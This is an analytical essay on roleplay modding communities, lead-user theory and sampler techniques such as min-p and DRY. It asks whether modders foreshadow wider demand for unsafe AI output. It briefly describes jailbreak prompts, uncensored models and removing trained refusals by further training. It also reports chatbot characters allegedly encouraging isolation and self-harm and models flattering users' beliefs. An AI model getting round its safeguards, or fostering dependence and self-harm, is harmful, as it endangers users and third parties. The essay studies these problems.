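# What roleplay modding communities reveal about latent demand for unsafe AI behaviour

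## Who modifies language models for roleplay, and what counts as unsafe?

Roleplay with a language model is interactive fiction in which a person and the model write as characters. The person types dialogue or narration, the model responds in the same way, and the story continues for as long as the person wants. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that people were already improvising scenes together on LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord before language models took the place of the other writer. Most players use a company's product as it is. A smaller group, the modders, alter it by rewriting the prompts, changing the settings, swapping in another model, or finding ways around the model's refusals.

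Scholars of innovation would ask whether these modders are lead users, people who have a need before most of a market does and who gain enough from a solution to build one. Their homemade solutions may be rough early versions of something that ordinary customers will want later. Latent demand, a related idea, is demand that does not show in sales or usage because the product is missing, the seller refuses to supply it, or buyers hide what they want. A company will miss this demand if it studies only what customers already do with its product.

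AI companies refuse much of what roleplay modders want, and the modders work to get it anyway. Is their effort an early sign that many more people will ask these companies for the same things and put pressure on their safety policies? If so, should the companies watch these communities or work with them?

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Before each reply, the front end (the program the user chats through) combines general instructions, a description of the character, the conversation so far and the user's newest message into one text. This text is called the context, and it has a maximum length. *Sukino's Findings*, a hobbyist's index of roleplay guides, explains that the model can draw only on its training data and the context. Each new chat therefore starts with nothing from earlier ones, and in a long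 chat the oldest messages drop out to make room for the newest.

The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A rule called the sampler picks one, and the software adds it to the end of the text. These steps repeat until the sampler picks a token that ends the reply.

Users of the more open front ends can adjust the sampler. Its most familiar setting is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

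p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a story has reached the words "The knight drew his", and the model gives "sword" a probability of 60%, "blade" 30% and "breath" 10%. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities without changing the model itself. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, which makes the prose more predictable. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the story continues with "breath" more often.

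A character is just more text in the model's context. SillyTavern, the best-known front end among hobbyists, stores it in a character card, a shareable file of prompts that set the model's behaviour. Even very little text has an effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Instructed to be a researcher who gathers and weighs information, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a researcher. When asked whether it was a large language model, it said in one reply that it was, but that it was also an engineer.

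Much of the tinkering is meant to make up for models' weaknesses at roleplay and has nothing to do with safety. Sukino describes current models as work assistants first, whose makers have not trained them to stay in character, remember plot details or move a story forward.

### Where the safety limits sit

Developers build some limits into the model itself. During training, they reward it for declining certain requests, which makes a refusal the most likely response to them. The same parameters produce these refusals and everything else the model writes.

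Content filters are systems separate from the model that block or flag text entering or leaving it. They can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI, a large roleplay site, applied a basic keyword filter to the text users enter to create characters. They still found a character whose description contained the word "pedophile", and it was still on the site several months after they reported it.

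Companies also set usage rules, the terms on which people may use their services. They enforce these rules by logging activity, blocking requests and closing accounts, all of which Sukino warns newcomers to expect from online services. The rules also bind businesses that build on another company's model. In *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots*, Jan Zoltkowski, who founded the roleplay site JanitorAI, recalls that OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist order over users' roleplay when the site opened in 2023.

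Age limits depend on the user's age, regardless of what the text contains. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in October 2025 and ended it over several months, according to a sworn declaration by its chief executive, summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

When someone downloads an open-weight model, the trained refusals are the only one of these limits that comes with it. On a home computer, no company filters the text, reads the logs or checks anyone's age. A licence may forbid certain uses, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach. The user can also remove the refusals by training the model further, because they are stored in parameters the user now has, or can download an uncensored model, a copy that someone else has already altered so that it seldom refuses.

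### The communities and their size

Hosted character sites have by far the most users. On Character.AI, which former Google engineers founded in 2021, people write characters and publish them for others to chat with. In a declaration of October 2026, its chief executive put its audience at about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the site. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put the audience at over 20 million in a complaint filed in January. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether its numbers date from before or after the company shut minors out of open-ended chat, so the gap could reflect the loss of teenage users, a different way of counting, or both.

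Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several families had sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) named a winning bidder that intends to keep the platform running, subject to a court hearing on December 7 and 8. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general count 2.1 million such accounts among more than 21 million American ones.

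JanitorAI permits explicit material and attracts a different audience. According to Forbes' *Three Dudes Run The Biggest AI Romantic Fantasy Site For Women* (2026), it has 2.5 million daily users and claims more than 15 million in total. The company estimates that 70 to 80% of its users identify as women. Nearly 400,000 people have joined its server on Discord, a chat service, where smaller groups work like writers' rooms. The most enthusiastic creators learn scripting, and some have written guides hundreds of pages long.

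People who want more control install their own front end, usually SillyTavern, and connect it to a model that a company runs, either paying for access or using a free allowance. Volunteers started SillyTavern in February 2023 as an offshoot of an earlier program, and by its own count more than 300 people have contributed to it. It supplies only the interface, and its developers describe the steep learning curve as part of the fun. The number of users is much harder to determine, because the program runs on each user's own machine and needs no central list of accounts. The closest measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the hosts of many different models. A 2026 version of its *Roleplay Rankings* put JanitorAI first, with 31.2 billion tokens, and SillyTavern second. But tokens are a poor guide to the number of people, because the front end resends the context with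 every message, so one person deep in a long story can use as many tokens as many casual users combined.

The last group runs open-weight models at home. Sukino's guide recommends a graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, and lists the attractions as privacy, no cost and no censorship. But Sukino tells most readers not to bother, because free or cheap online models now outperform anything an ordinary computer can run. Nobody has a good count of this group either. The advice suggests that home users are a minority even among modders, and that many who keep running models at home care more about privacy or avoiding usage limits than about the quality of the writing.

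Modders share nearly everything they make. SillyTavern has an official Discord server and a Reddit forum, and cards and settings circulate on file repositories such as Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and data. A typical upload is a preset, a bundle of prompts and sampler settings that others can load in one step. In *Silly Tavern Presets*, for example, Sphiratrioth gives away templates, system prompts and sampler values, and asks only for occasional small donations. Sukino's index exists because the rest is scattered across Reddit threads, Discord chats and personal pages. Outsiders can read much of this material, but what people post in public may not match what they do in private chats.

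Few players modify anything deeply. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) gathered 2.1 million English-language greetings, the opening messages of characters, from around a million creators, when the site had over 20 million monthly users. Creators can also add a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000. Only 33% of the characters in the sample had a long description, and 4% had a definition. Attention is even more uneven. In Kieserman and colleagues' data, a typical character from a random sample had drawn about 800 messages, while a typical one from the most popular group had drawn nearly 29 million. A few thousand authors therefore shape much of what the site's users read. Those authors are unusual, and the modders who change samplers or retrain models are even more so.

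### Five kinds of unsafe behaviour

Companies, journalists and the modders themselves apply "unsafe", "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work) to things that have little in common. It helps to sort these things by who could be hurt.

1. Legal adult fiction: explicit stories about adult characters, written by and for adults. Many providers bar it, although the law in most places where they do business does not.
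2. Violent or cruel fiction: murder, torture, abuse and domination within a story. One JanitorAI creator whom Forbes interviewed invented a town whose glossy new church is a front for organ harvesting.
3. Harm to the user: exchanges that may feed dependence, isolation, delusion or self-harm in the person at the keyboard.
4. Wrongs to others: material that sexualises minors, or that degrades or sexually depicts real people who have not agreed to it.
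5. Criminal instructions: directions that would work outside the story, for making a weapon, say, or breaking into a computer system.

Adult fiction counts as unsafe mainly because providers have chosen to exclude it, for reasons that include reputation, payment processors and the difficulty of keeping children out. Zoltkowski writes that xAI, Meta and OpenAI all later decided to open their chatbots to erotica, although OpenAI had once threatened JanitorAI. Violent fiction is common in novels and films, and companies disagree about how much of it to allow.

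Roleplay can also harm the user, even when the words are mild. The Kentucky complaint alleges that Character.AI "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation", and the company settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide earlier in 2026. A keyword filter would find little to flag if a character told a lonely teenager every night that nobody else understands them. This harm can occur without anyone evading a safeguard. Hobbyists know the risk. Sukino's guide recommends uncensored software throughout, but it warns readers against relying on these models for therapy or emotional support because the models soon start to agree with whatever the user believes.

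A player's consent does not make roleplay safe when the material wrongs other people. On Chub, a character-sharing site that opened in 2023, Fortune found text scenarios that sexualised children. Real people who appear in someone's sexual roleplay have not agreed to it either, though the same site may also host a harmless parody of a politician. Criminal instructions are still useful when a fictional character gives them, as when a wizard in a story recites a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

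One conversation can belong to several kinds at once, and its classification can depend on who the user is. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after what Harrison Dupré describes as a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. Similar scenes with an adult user and adult characters might have been ordinary adult fiction.

Using a single word for all five also makes the evidence about demand misleading. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to write a love scene gets a model that seldom refuses anything else either, so we can't tell from the number of downloads, of these models or of presets that promise fewer refusals, which refusals people wanted to avoid. If an analyst counts every such download as "demand for unsafe AI", a large demand for explicit romance will look like a large demand for weapons recipes. The analyst could also make the opposite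 mistake and, because most romance is obviously harmless, overlook a small group who want something much worse. Anyone who claims that modders foreshadow a wider market has to specify which of the five they mean, because evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

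## What does lead-user theory claim, and how well has it held up?

The theory goes back to *Lead Users*, a 1986 paper by Eric von Hippel of MIT. Companies usually ask typical customers what they would like next. Von Hippel argued that in a fast-changing market typical customers can't give a good answer, because people find it hard to judge things outside their own experience. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he cites an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, who set people a problem they could solve only by bending a paper clip into a hook. Those who had just seen the clip holding papers together were less likely to think of bending it.

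Von Hippel proposed consulting lead users, whom he defined as people who have a need months or years before it becomes general in the market and who stand to benefit significantly from a solution.

The first condition makes lead users useful for forecasting because their present experience resembles what other customers will experience later, even though their imagination is as limited as anyone's. The second matters because people who expect a large gain work harder on a solution, so a company that finds them may get a working prototype as well as a description of the need.

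The first condition refers to the future. Someone with an unusual need today counts as a lead user only if the market later comes to share it, and nobody can check that in advance. So researchers rely on stand-ins, such as how far along a known trend a person is, how dissatisfied they are with existing products, and whether they have built their own. The evidence can show whether these stand-ins pick out the right people.

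### Circuit boards, 3M and kitesurfers

The first test concerned software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic products. Urban and von Hippel (1986), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, first asked expert engineers where the field was heading and were told it was moving towards denser boards. They then asked 136 users of the software how dense their boards were, how satisfied they were with the systems on sale, and whether they had built their own.

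A cluster analysis, which groups respondents by the similarity of their answers, put 38 of them in one group and 98 in the other. The 38, the lead users, designed boards with more layers (7.1 on average, against 4.0), had started using such software seven years earlier and were less satisfied with it. Among the lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the rest. Von Hippel's later lecture slides, *Many users innovate*, give slightly different figures of 82% of 33 lead users and 1% of 99 others.

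This famous gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether a firm had built its own system was one of the answers used to form the groups, and it separated them more than any other answer did. The result shows that building, dissatisfaction and dense boards tended to go together, but not that lead users identified in some other way would be builders.

Suppliers also underestimated how often customers built their own systems, a less famous result that may be more relevant to AI companies. They had told the researchers that customers would rarely do this because it cost too much and took too much expertise. But 23% of the firms in the same survey had done it, and one had spent more than 25 person-years on it.

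Urban and von Hippel then tested whether other people wanted what lead users had made. Experts from five lead-user firms designed the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. The researchers sent the surveyed users a one-page description of this design, along with descriptions of two other systems. One was the best system on the market, and the other was built by a lead user to lay out curved boards, which few firms needed to do. Among 71 usable replies, 78.6% put the group's design first, 4.9% chose the commercial system, 6.5% chose the one for curved boards, and the rest preferred what they already had. Among the 60 replies that could be split into lead and ordinary users, 80.5% of ordinary users put the group's design first, not far below the 92.3% of lead users who did.

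That is good evidence that these lead users' needs were widely shared. But the respondents were choosing between descriptions and didn't have to buy anything. The researchers also didn't ask ordinary users to design a competing system, so we can't tell how much of the appeal came from the designers being lead users. Five capable engineers from ordinary firms, told to combine the best features they had, might also have designed something respondents preferred to the products on sale.

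Lilien, Morrison and colleagues (2002) made such a comparison at 3M, an American manufacturer where some business units had adopted the lead-user method and others had not. According to a summary in *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015), ideas from lead-user projects were expected to bring in eight times as much annual revenue as those from traditional projects. These were forecasts, not recorded sales, though a gap that large could remain even if the forecasts were quite optimistic. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, object that the study relied on subjective and personal measures of performance, and that many later researchers cited it without examining it closely.

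The most informative test of the theory among hobbyists is a study of kitesurfers. Franke, von Hippel and Schreier (2005), in *Finding commercially attractive user innovations*, collected 456 replies from members of 15 online kitesurfing communities. The sport was moving towards higher, longer and more difficult jumps, so they measured how far ahead of the trend each rider was by the jumps that rider could do. They measured expected benefit separately, by asking riders how much they agreed with statements such as that they had needs no product on the market met. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.14, so a rider could easily score high on one and low on the other.

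140 riders reported an idea for new or better equipment. Six experts from the kite trade accepted 88 of these ideas as real innovations, and at least four of the six considered 26 of them outstanding. Riders who scored higher on trend position or expected benefit were more likely to have innovated. Among the innovators, however, only trend position predicted whether an idea was outstanding. A one-unit rise in the trend score multiplied the odds of an outstanding idea by about four (the estimated coefficient was 1.37, and e^1.37 ≈ 3.9), while expected benefit made practically no difference.

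A strong need helps explain why someone spends months altering a product, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether other people will want the altered version. Technical skill and helpful friends also mattered, and roleplay communities have plenty of both.

The kitesurfing study has its own weaknesses. The experts barely agreed on which ideas were outstanding, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also judged each idea's prospects at the time, and the researchers did not track which ideas later sold.

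### Customers who predict failure

Anderson and colleagues showed that enthusiastic early customers are not always good news for a company. They studied a chain of American convenience stores, using sales records from 111 stores and over 10 million transactions by 127,925 shoppers with loyalty cards. Of 8,809 new products, 40% were still on sale three years after they were introduced, and the researchers counted the rest as failures.

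They took one set of new products and worked out, for each shopper who had bought at least two of them, what share had failed:

flop affinity = failed new products bought / all new products bought

They then examined who bought each of a second, later set of products in its first 15 weeks. As expected, products with higher total sales were more likely to survive, but those with higher sales to shoppers with a high flop affinity were less likely to. These shoppers are the harbinger customers, whose early purchases of a product predict that it will fail.

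The effect can be large. Suppose half of a product's early sales go to the quarter or so of shoppers with the worst records. In the researchers' model, the product's predicted chance of survival then falls from about 40% to under 1% as total early sales rise from 0 to 100 units. If half go to the shoppers with the best records instead, the predicted chance rises to 72%. Shoppers who repeatedly bought products that later failed were an even worse sign than those who had tried them once.

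Its value for forecasting was more modest. A model that used only total early sales correctly predicted 55% of outcomes for products held back for testing, hardly better than assuming that every product would fail. A model that also included who was buying got 61% right.

Anderson and colleagues think the explanation is unusual taste, because harbinger customers also bought more of the established products that hardly anyone else bought. Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, found the same pattern in neighbourhoods. Households in some American postal districts tended to buy new products that failed, and they also donated to election candidates who were less likely to win. Data on people who moved house suggest that this was mostly because similar people chose to live in the same places, and much less because neighbours influenced each other.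 Online communities also form by choice, perhaps even more than neighbourhoods do, so a roleplay server with thousands of members who want the same thing may already include most of the people who will ever want it.

### How both findings can be true

Lead users and harbinger customers are both early and keen, so enthusiasm alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in whether the rest of the market comes to share their taste. Lead-user theory includes this in its definition, so a person whose needs never become general was never a lead user. Harbinger customers are people whose tastes the market repeatedly fails to adopt.

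The circuit-board study contains an example of each. The engineers who wanted to fit more onto a flat board had a need that was spreading through their industry. The engineer who wanted curved boards also had a real problem and had built a real solution, but hardly anyone else preferred it.

Urban and von Hippel wrote that when lead users like a product and other people don't, the others may come to like it as their needs change, or they may never do so. They suggested that wider appeal is more likely if ordinary users judge products by the same standards as lead users, and if ordinary users with more expertise like the new product better. They considered it less likely if the lead users disagree among themselves, or if the most expert ordinary users show little interest.

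Failure also means something different for software than for groceries. A convenience store has limited shelf space and drops whatever sells slowly, but an online service could survive for years on a taste that one person in 200 has. Harbinger-like customers might therefore keep a roleplay product in business even if most users never want it, so its survival would be poor evidence that the taste had spread. Anderson and colleagues also caution that their evidence comes from a single retailer of everyday goods, with an average price of about $4 an item. Buying an odd flavour of lemonade takes much less commitment than building software, and nobody has yet run the same test on people who modify products.

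### Cases chosen after they succeeded

Many of the best-known examples of user innovation are success stories. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel describes how Larry Stanley, a windsurfer in Hawaii, began jumping waves in the late 1970s on a board with footstraps, which kept him and the board together in the air. Within a day or two, his friends had fitted straps to their own boards. By 1998, more than a million people windsurfed, and many of the boards on sale included features that users had developed. Von Hippel's slides also list the mountain bike, the sports bra, Gatorade and correction fluid.

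We know these stories because the inventions spread. Other windsurfers presumably attached things to their boards that nobody copied or wrote about. We can learn from a collection of successes how often successful products began with users, but a company looking at a new hobbyist practice needs to know how often such practices succeed.

Researchers can get closer to that by starting with a group of users and counting everything they make. Franke and colleagues cite two studies that did this. In one, 48% of the innovations that surgeons at German university clinics had developed had become commercial products or were going to. In the other, judges thought 31% of mountain bikers' innovations would find many users if someone produced them. So even in fields known for inventive users, more than half of what people made had no obvious wider market.

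A made-up example shows how much the failures matter. Suppose that 10% of hobbyist practices eventually spread to ordinary users. Suppose also that there is some lead-user signal, perhaps that the inventors are well ahead on a recognised trend, and that it appears in 80% of the practices that spread and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 practices, 100 will spread, and 80 of these show the signal. Of the 900 that won't spread, 270 show it too. An analyst who sees the signal is therefore looking at one of 350 practices, only 80 of which will spread. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

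P(spreads | signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

The signal is useful because it raises a practice's chance of success from 10% to about 23%, while its absence lowers that chance to about 3%. But more than three-quarters of the practices with the signal will still fail. Someone who studied only the successes would see the signal in four out of five of them and might conclude that it was nearly decisive.

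The answer depends heavily on how many practices spread and how often the signal appears in those that don't, and success stories leave out both numbers. If only 2% of practices spread, the signal raises the chance to just 5%. If 10% spread and the signal appears in 10% of the failures instead of 30%, it raises the chance to 47%. A second signal would help if it were independent of the first, but many of the obvious candidates aren't. Dissatisfied modders are also the ones who rebuild the product and complain about it online, so counting all three as separate evidence would make a forecaster far too confident.

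### When the need is for something forbidden

In the cases so far, a company that discovered a need, such as safer release systems for kites, would normally be glad to meet it. But AI companies already know about much of what roleplay modders want and have decided not to provide it. Some of their modding is what scholars call outlaw innovation, in which users break a maker's rules or the law.

Franke and colleagues suggest that people ahead of a trend often build their own equipment because the early market is too small and uncertain for manufacturers to serve. A modder who gets around a refusal has also found nothing suitable on sale, but perhaps only because the company chose not to sell it. Building the mod, one of the usual stand-ins for being ahead of a trend, therefore doesn't help us tell whether the modder is early or wants something that most people never will.

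Demand and supply therefore need separate forecasts. The chance that a practice becomes a product on general sale is the chance that many people come to want it, multiplied by the chance that somebody will supply it if they do. If the chance of widespread demand is 23%, as in the example above, and there is a one-in-four chance that a mainstream company would then supply the practice, the chance of seeing it on general sale is about 6%. The chance that demand spreads but mainstream companies keep refusing is about 17%.

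That 17% is latent demand, and it would put pressure on a company's safety policies as customers complained, looked for ways around the refusals or moved to a competitor. The two forecasts also need different evidence, because what people want may change slowly, while a new law, a lawsuit or a payment processor's rules can within a week change what companies will supply.

### Four questions to ask of any practice

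1. Is the need growing in the wider market? The trend should be visible outside the hobby. Circuit boards had been getting denser for years before anyone went looking for lead users. Growth within a roleplay community may mean only that more people with the same unusual taste have found it.
2. Is the benefit high? The time and money people spend on a solution are the usual measure, but some of them enjoy the work itself. Von Hippel compares such people to crossword fans, who would not thank anyone for a completed puzzle. Modders who stop tinkering once a finished product does the job probably wanted the result. Those who carry on may have wanted the hobby.
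3. Is the taste common or peculiar? The most direct way to find out is to offer the result to people who had no part in making it, as Urban and von Hippel did. Modders' own enthusiasm can't settle this, because harbinger customers are enthusiastic too.
4. Can a lawful supplier meet it? For explicit fiction written by and for adults, the answer in many places is yes, and JanitorAI already does. No lawful company could sell working directions for making a nerve agent, however many people asked for them, and a rise in requests would be a reason to strengthen the safeguards.

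## What do roleplayers change, and which changes have spread?

Most modding starts with an ordinary complaint about the writing. A character forgets her own sister, the prose is flat, or the model repeats the same phrase in every reply. To fix these problems, roleplayers change the text the model receives, the way the software picks each word, or the model itself.

### Changing what the model reads

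Character cards make characters more consistent. The front end resends the card with every message, so a knight who fears horses should still fear them 200 messages later, when the first scene has dropped out of the context.

World notes, which hobbyists often call lorebooks, do the same for the setting. Each note describes a place, person or event and has a few trigger words. The front end adds the note to the context only when one of those words appears in the recent conversation. If a player has written 200 notes of 100 tokens each, the full set takes up 20,000 tokens, which is more than the 16,384-token context Sukino suggests for someone running a model on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. A scene that triggers five notes adds only 500 tokens.

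Presets are mostly about style. One version of Sphiratrioth's preset aims for replies of about 150 tokens, half dialogue and half narration. Another allows about 350 tokens, two-thirds of it narration. Users can choose between first and third person, or swap roles with the model, so that the user runs the game like the referee of a tabletop adventure and the model plays the hero. The collection also includes scripts that delete a sentence cut off by the length limit. A good part of the instructions covers how to match the preset's layout to the one used in the model's training.

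### Changing how the software picks words

Raising the temperature makes a story less predictable, but it also makes nonsense more likely. A model's vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of them would be wrong at any given point in a sentence. Each wrong token is very unlikely, but the combined chance of picking one can be serious. Most software therefore discards the unlikely tokens before choosing from the rest.

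The usual rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. It works badly at high temperatures, where the probabilities are so even that it takes a huge number of tokens to reach that share. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that top-p kept in ten models. The median was 2 at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2.

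Min-p, which came from hobbyists, compares each token with the most likely one. It keeps a token if

p(token) ≥ f × p(most likely token)

where f is a fraction that the user sets, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. Suppose the model gives six possible next words probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and f is 0.1. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the first four words stay and the last two go. The four remaining probabilities add up to 0.95. Dividing each by 0.95 makes them add up to one again, at about 0.53, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.11, and the software picks from those.

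The threshold rises and falls with the model's confidence. If the top word has a probability of 0.90, another word needs at least 0.09 to stay in, but if the top word has only 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.005. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on two sentences at a temperature of 3. The first defines a rainbow and breaks off just before the word "light". Top-p leaves "water" and "sunshine" among the options, while min-p leaves only "light", at 81%, and "sunlight", at 19%. The second breaks off at the start of a sword fight, where many continuations would make sense, and min-p keeps all six of the leading ones. The paper illustrates why this is useful with fantasy roleplay, where a player wants variety when the model invents a character's name and accuracy when the name comes up again later.

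The effect of min-p also depends on whether the software applies it before or after the temperature. If the temperature comes first, it evens out the probabilities and more tokens pass the min-p threshold. Sphiratrioth's presets apply min-p first and tell users that this is the correct order. Roush and colleagues later tested both orders. With min-p first, the text was about as good at a temperature of 3 as at 1, but with the temperature first, it scored close to the minimum.

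DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", stops a model from getting stuck in a loop. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, an independent researcher, proposed it in 2024. Older repetition penalties make every word that has already appeared less likely, including words the story needs, such as the hero's name. DRY checks whether the last few tokens match a sequence from earlier in the text. If they do, it penalises only the token that would continue the copy, and the penalty grows quickly with n, the length of the match. With the usual default settings, and for matches of at least two tokens,

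penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

The software subtracts this penalty from the token's raw score. A match of two tokens divides the odds of continuing the copy by about 2, a match of five by about 73, and a match of eight by nearly ten billion. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks end a match, so a script can keep its layout of names and speeches.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found that DRY reduced word-for-word continuation of earlier text by 47%. But it can do harm outside fiction. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, report that DRY lowered models' scores on two maths tests by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points. It also missed many loops in lists and other structured text, where the marks that end a match come every few words. Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss in maths, but they tested a model with 70 billion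 parameters, while Chen and Wang's models had at most 9 billion. A rule against copying may do the most harm when a small model has to copy an expression exactly from one line of a calculation to the next.

Weidmann's other sampler, XTC ("Exclude Top Choices"), is meant to prevent clichés. When two or more tokens have a probability above some threshold, XTC sometimes removes all of them except the least likely. In the example above, min-p left four words at 53%, 21%, 16% and 11%. With a threshold of 10%, all four qualify, so when XTC acts it removes the first three, leaving only the fourth. In *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), 150 paid raters compared stories written with and without it, and 62.3% of the preferences for creativity went to XTC, with no loss of fluency. Modders are divided on it, and Sphiratrioth leaves it out because it feels too "loose".

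### Changing the model

Roleplayers also use fine-tuned models to avoid flat prose. Hobbyists take an open-weight model and train it further on fiction or roleplay so that it writes less like an office assistant. Sphiratrioth recommends more than a dozen of these models, including Rocinante, Celeste and Silicon Maid. Sukino says a bigger model is usually smarter but not necessarily a better writer. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer tend to stay closer to a character's description, but their prose can be drier.

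Some changes are meant to avoid refusals. People either download an uncensored model or use a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse.

Running a model at home gives privacy and avoids reliance on free online services, which have usage limits and may be withdrawn. Sukino's index records that Google ended free access to its Gemini Pro models in December 2025, and that OpenRouter's free tier allows 50 requests a day until the user has added $10 to an account. Each reply counts as a request, as does each retry, so a keen roleplayer could use up 50 in an evening.

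### How much modding is about refusals?

The best count of jailbreak prompts is three years old and covers ChatGPT users in general. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It classed 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks.

That share depends heavily on where the researchers looked. Five of the 14 sources supplied only jailbreaks, some because they were dedicated to jailbreaks and one because the researchers had collected only posts with that label. Without those five, the share falls to 832 out of 14,567, or 5.7%. It was 4.6% on FlowGPT, the largest general site in the study, and 0.6% on AIPRM, the second largest. These figures rely mostly on users' own labels, so they leave out any jailbreak that its author called something else.

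Roleplayers probably have more reason than most to avoid refusals, because many providers bar explicit stories. But they also share many things unrelated to refusals, and the study didn't cover samplers or models. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for roleplay communities, which would be hard to make because a single download often serves several purposes. For example, Sukino tells readers to choose a preset that will help the model roleplay "and get around any censorship", but Sphiratrioth's page doesn't mention refusals.

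Perhaps 5 to 20% of the presets, settings and models that roleplayers share are mainly meant to avoid refusals, though this range is a guess. The lower figure comes from the ChatGPT data. The upper figure allows for roleplayers' stronger motives and for unlabelled jailbreaks, but no direct count supports it. Including character cards would probably make the share much smaller, since people have published millions of them and most are just descriptions.

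The share of modders who have avoided a refusal could be far higher than the share of mods made for that purpose. Suppose 10% of mods are for avoiding refusals, and a typical modder has tried ten mods, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them was for avoiding refusals is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real choices aren't random, and thousands of people can use one popular jailbreak. So most modders could have got around a safety limit even if most modding has nothing to do with safety limits.

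### How min-p reached standard software

Min-p is the clearest case of a hobbyist technique that spread. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Andrew Baker had the idea, tested it and shared it with other hobbyists who used open-weight models. The project began as a test of whether small models could write varied and interesting stories. By late 2023, hobbyists could use min-p in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. The paper followed in July 2024 and was presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

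By May 2025, min-p was available in SillyTavern and in Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, which researchers and companies use to run models. A year later, *Min-k Sampling* (2026) listed min-p with top-k and top-p among the mainstream methods, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described it as "not yet standard in all inference frameworks".

This is full adoption, because the people who maintain those libraries took up a rule that one hobbyist devised and others made popular. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier academic method, contrastive decoding, had already used nearly the same threshold as one step in comparing a strong model with a weak one. Baker's contribution was to use the threshold alone, which made it simple enough for anyone to try.

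Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence in the original min-p paper and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better than other samplers. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the work began with a Stanford doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student had come to feel that all samplers were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

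The original paper included a study in which people rated stories for quality and diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it had left out a third of the scores, the ones for plain sampling with no cut-off. They restored those scores and made 12 comparisons between min-p and two other samplers, using only the settings meant to give more varied stories, partly on the advice of the researchers who proposed min-p. Min-p was significantly better in five comparisons, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. They also tested nine models of various families and sizes on school maths problems, and min-p did about as well as the other samplers when each had the same number of settings to try.

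They also challenged the evidence that min-p had spread. The authors had claimed that 54,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used it. They got this number by searching for "min-p", which also turned up many unrelated files, and they later withdrew it. By then, three of the four reviewers and the conference official who oversaw them had praised min-p's adoption. The claim of popularity had therefore helped the paper's reception, so we can't treat its success at the conference as independent evidence that min-p was popular or good.

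Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second study, in which people read one complete story instead of three short passages. They say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the same data and found that min-p did better only at settings that produced worse stories than other settings could.

The paper's own results fit that description. At a temperature of 0.7, the model Mistral 7B got 35% of a set of school maths problems right with min-p and 36% with top-p. At 1.5, it got 18% right with min-p and under 1% with top-p. Min-p prevented much of the loss in accuracy at the higher temperature, but someone who only wanted correct answers would have done better to lower the temperature.

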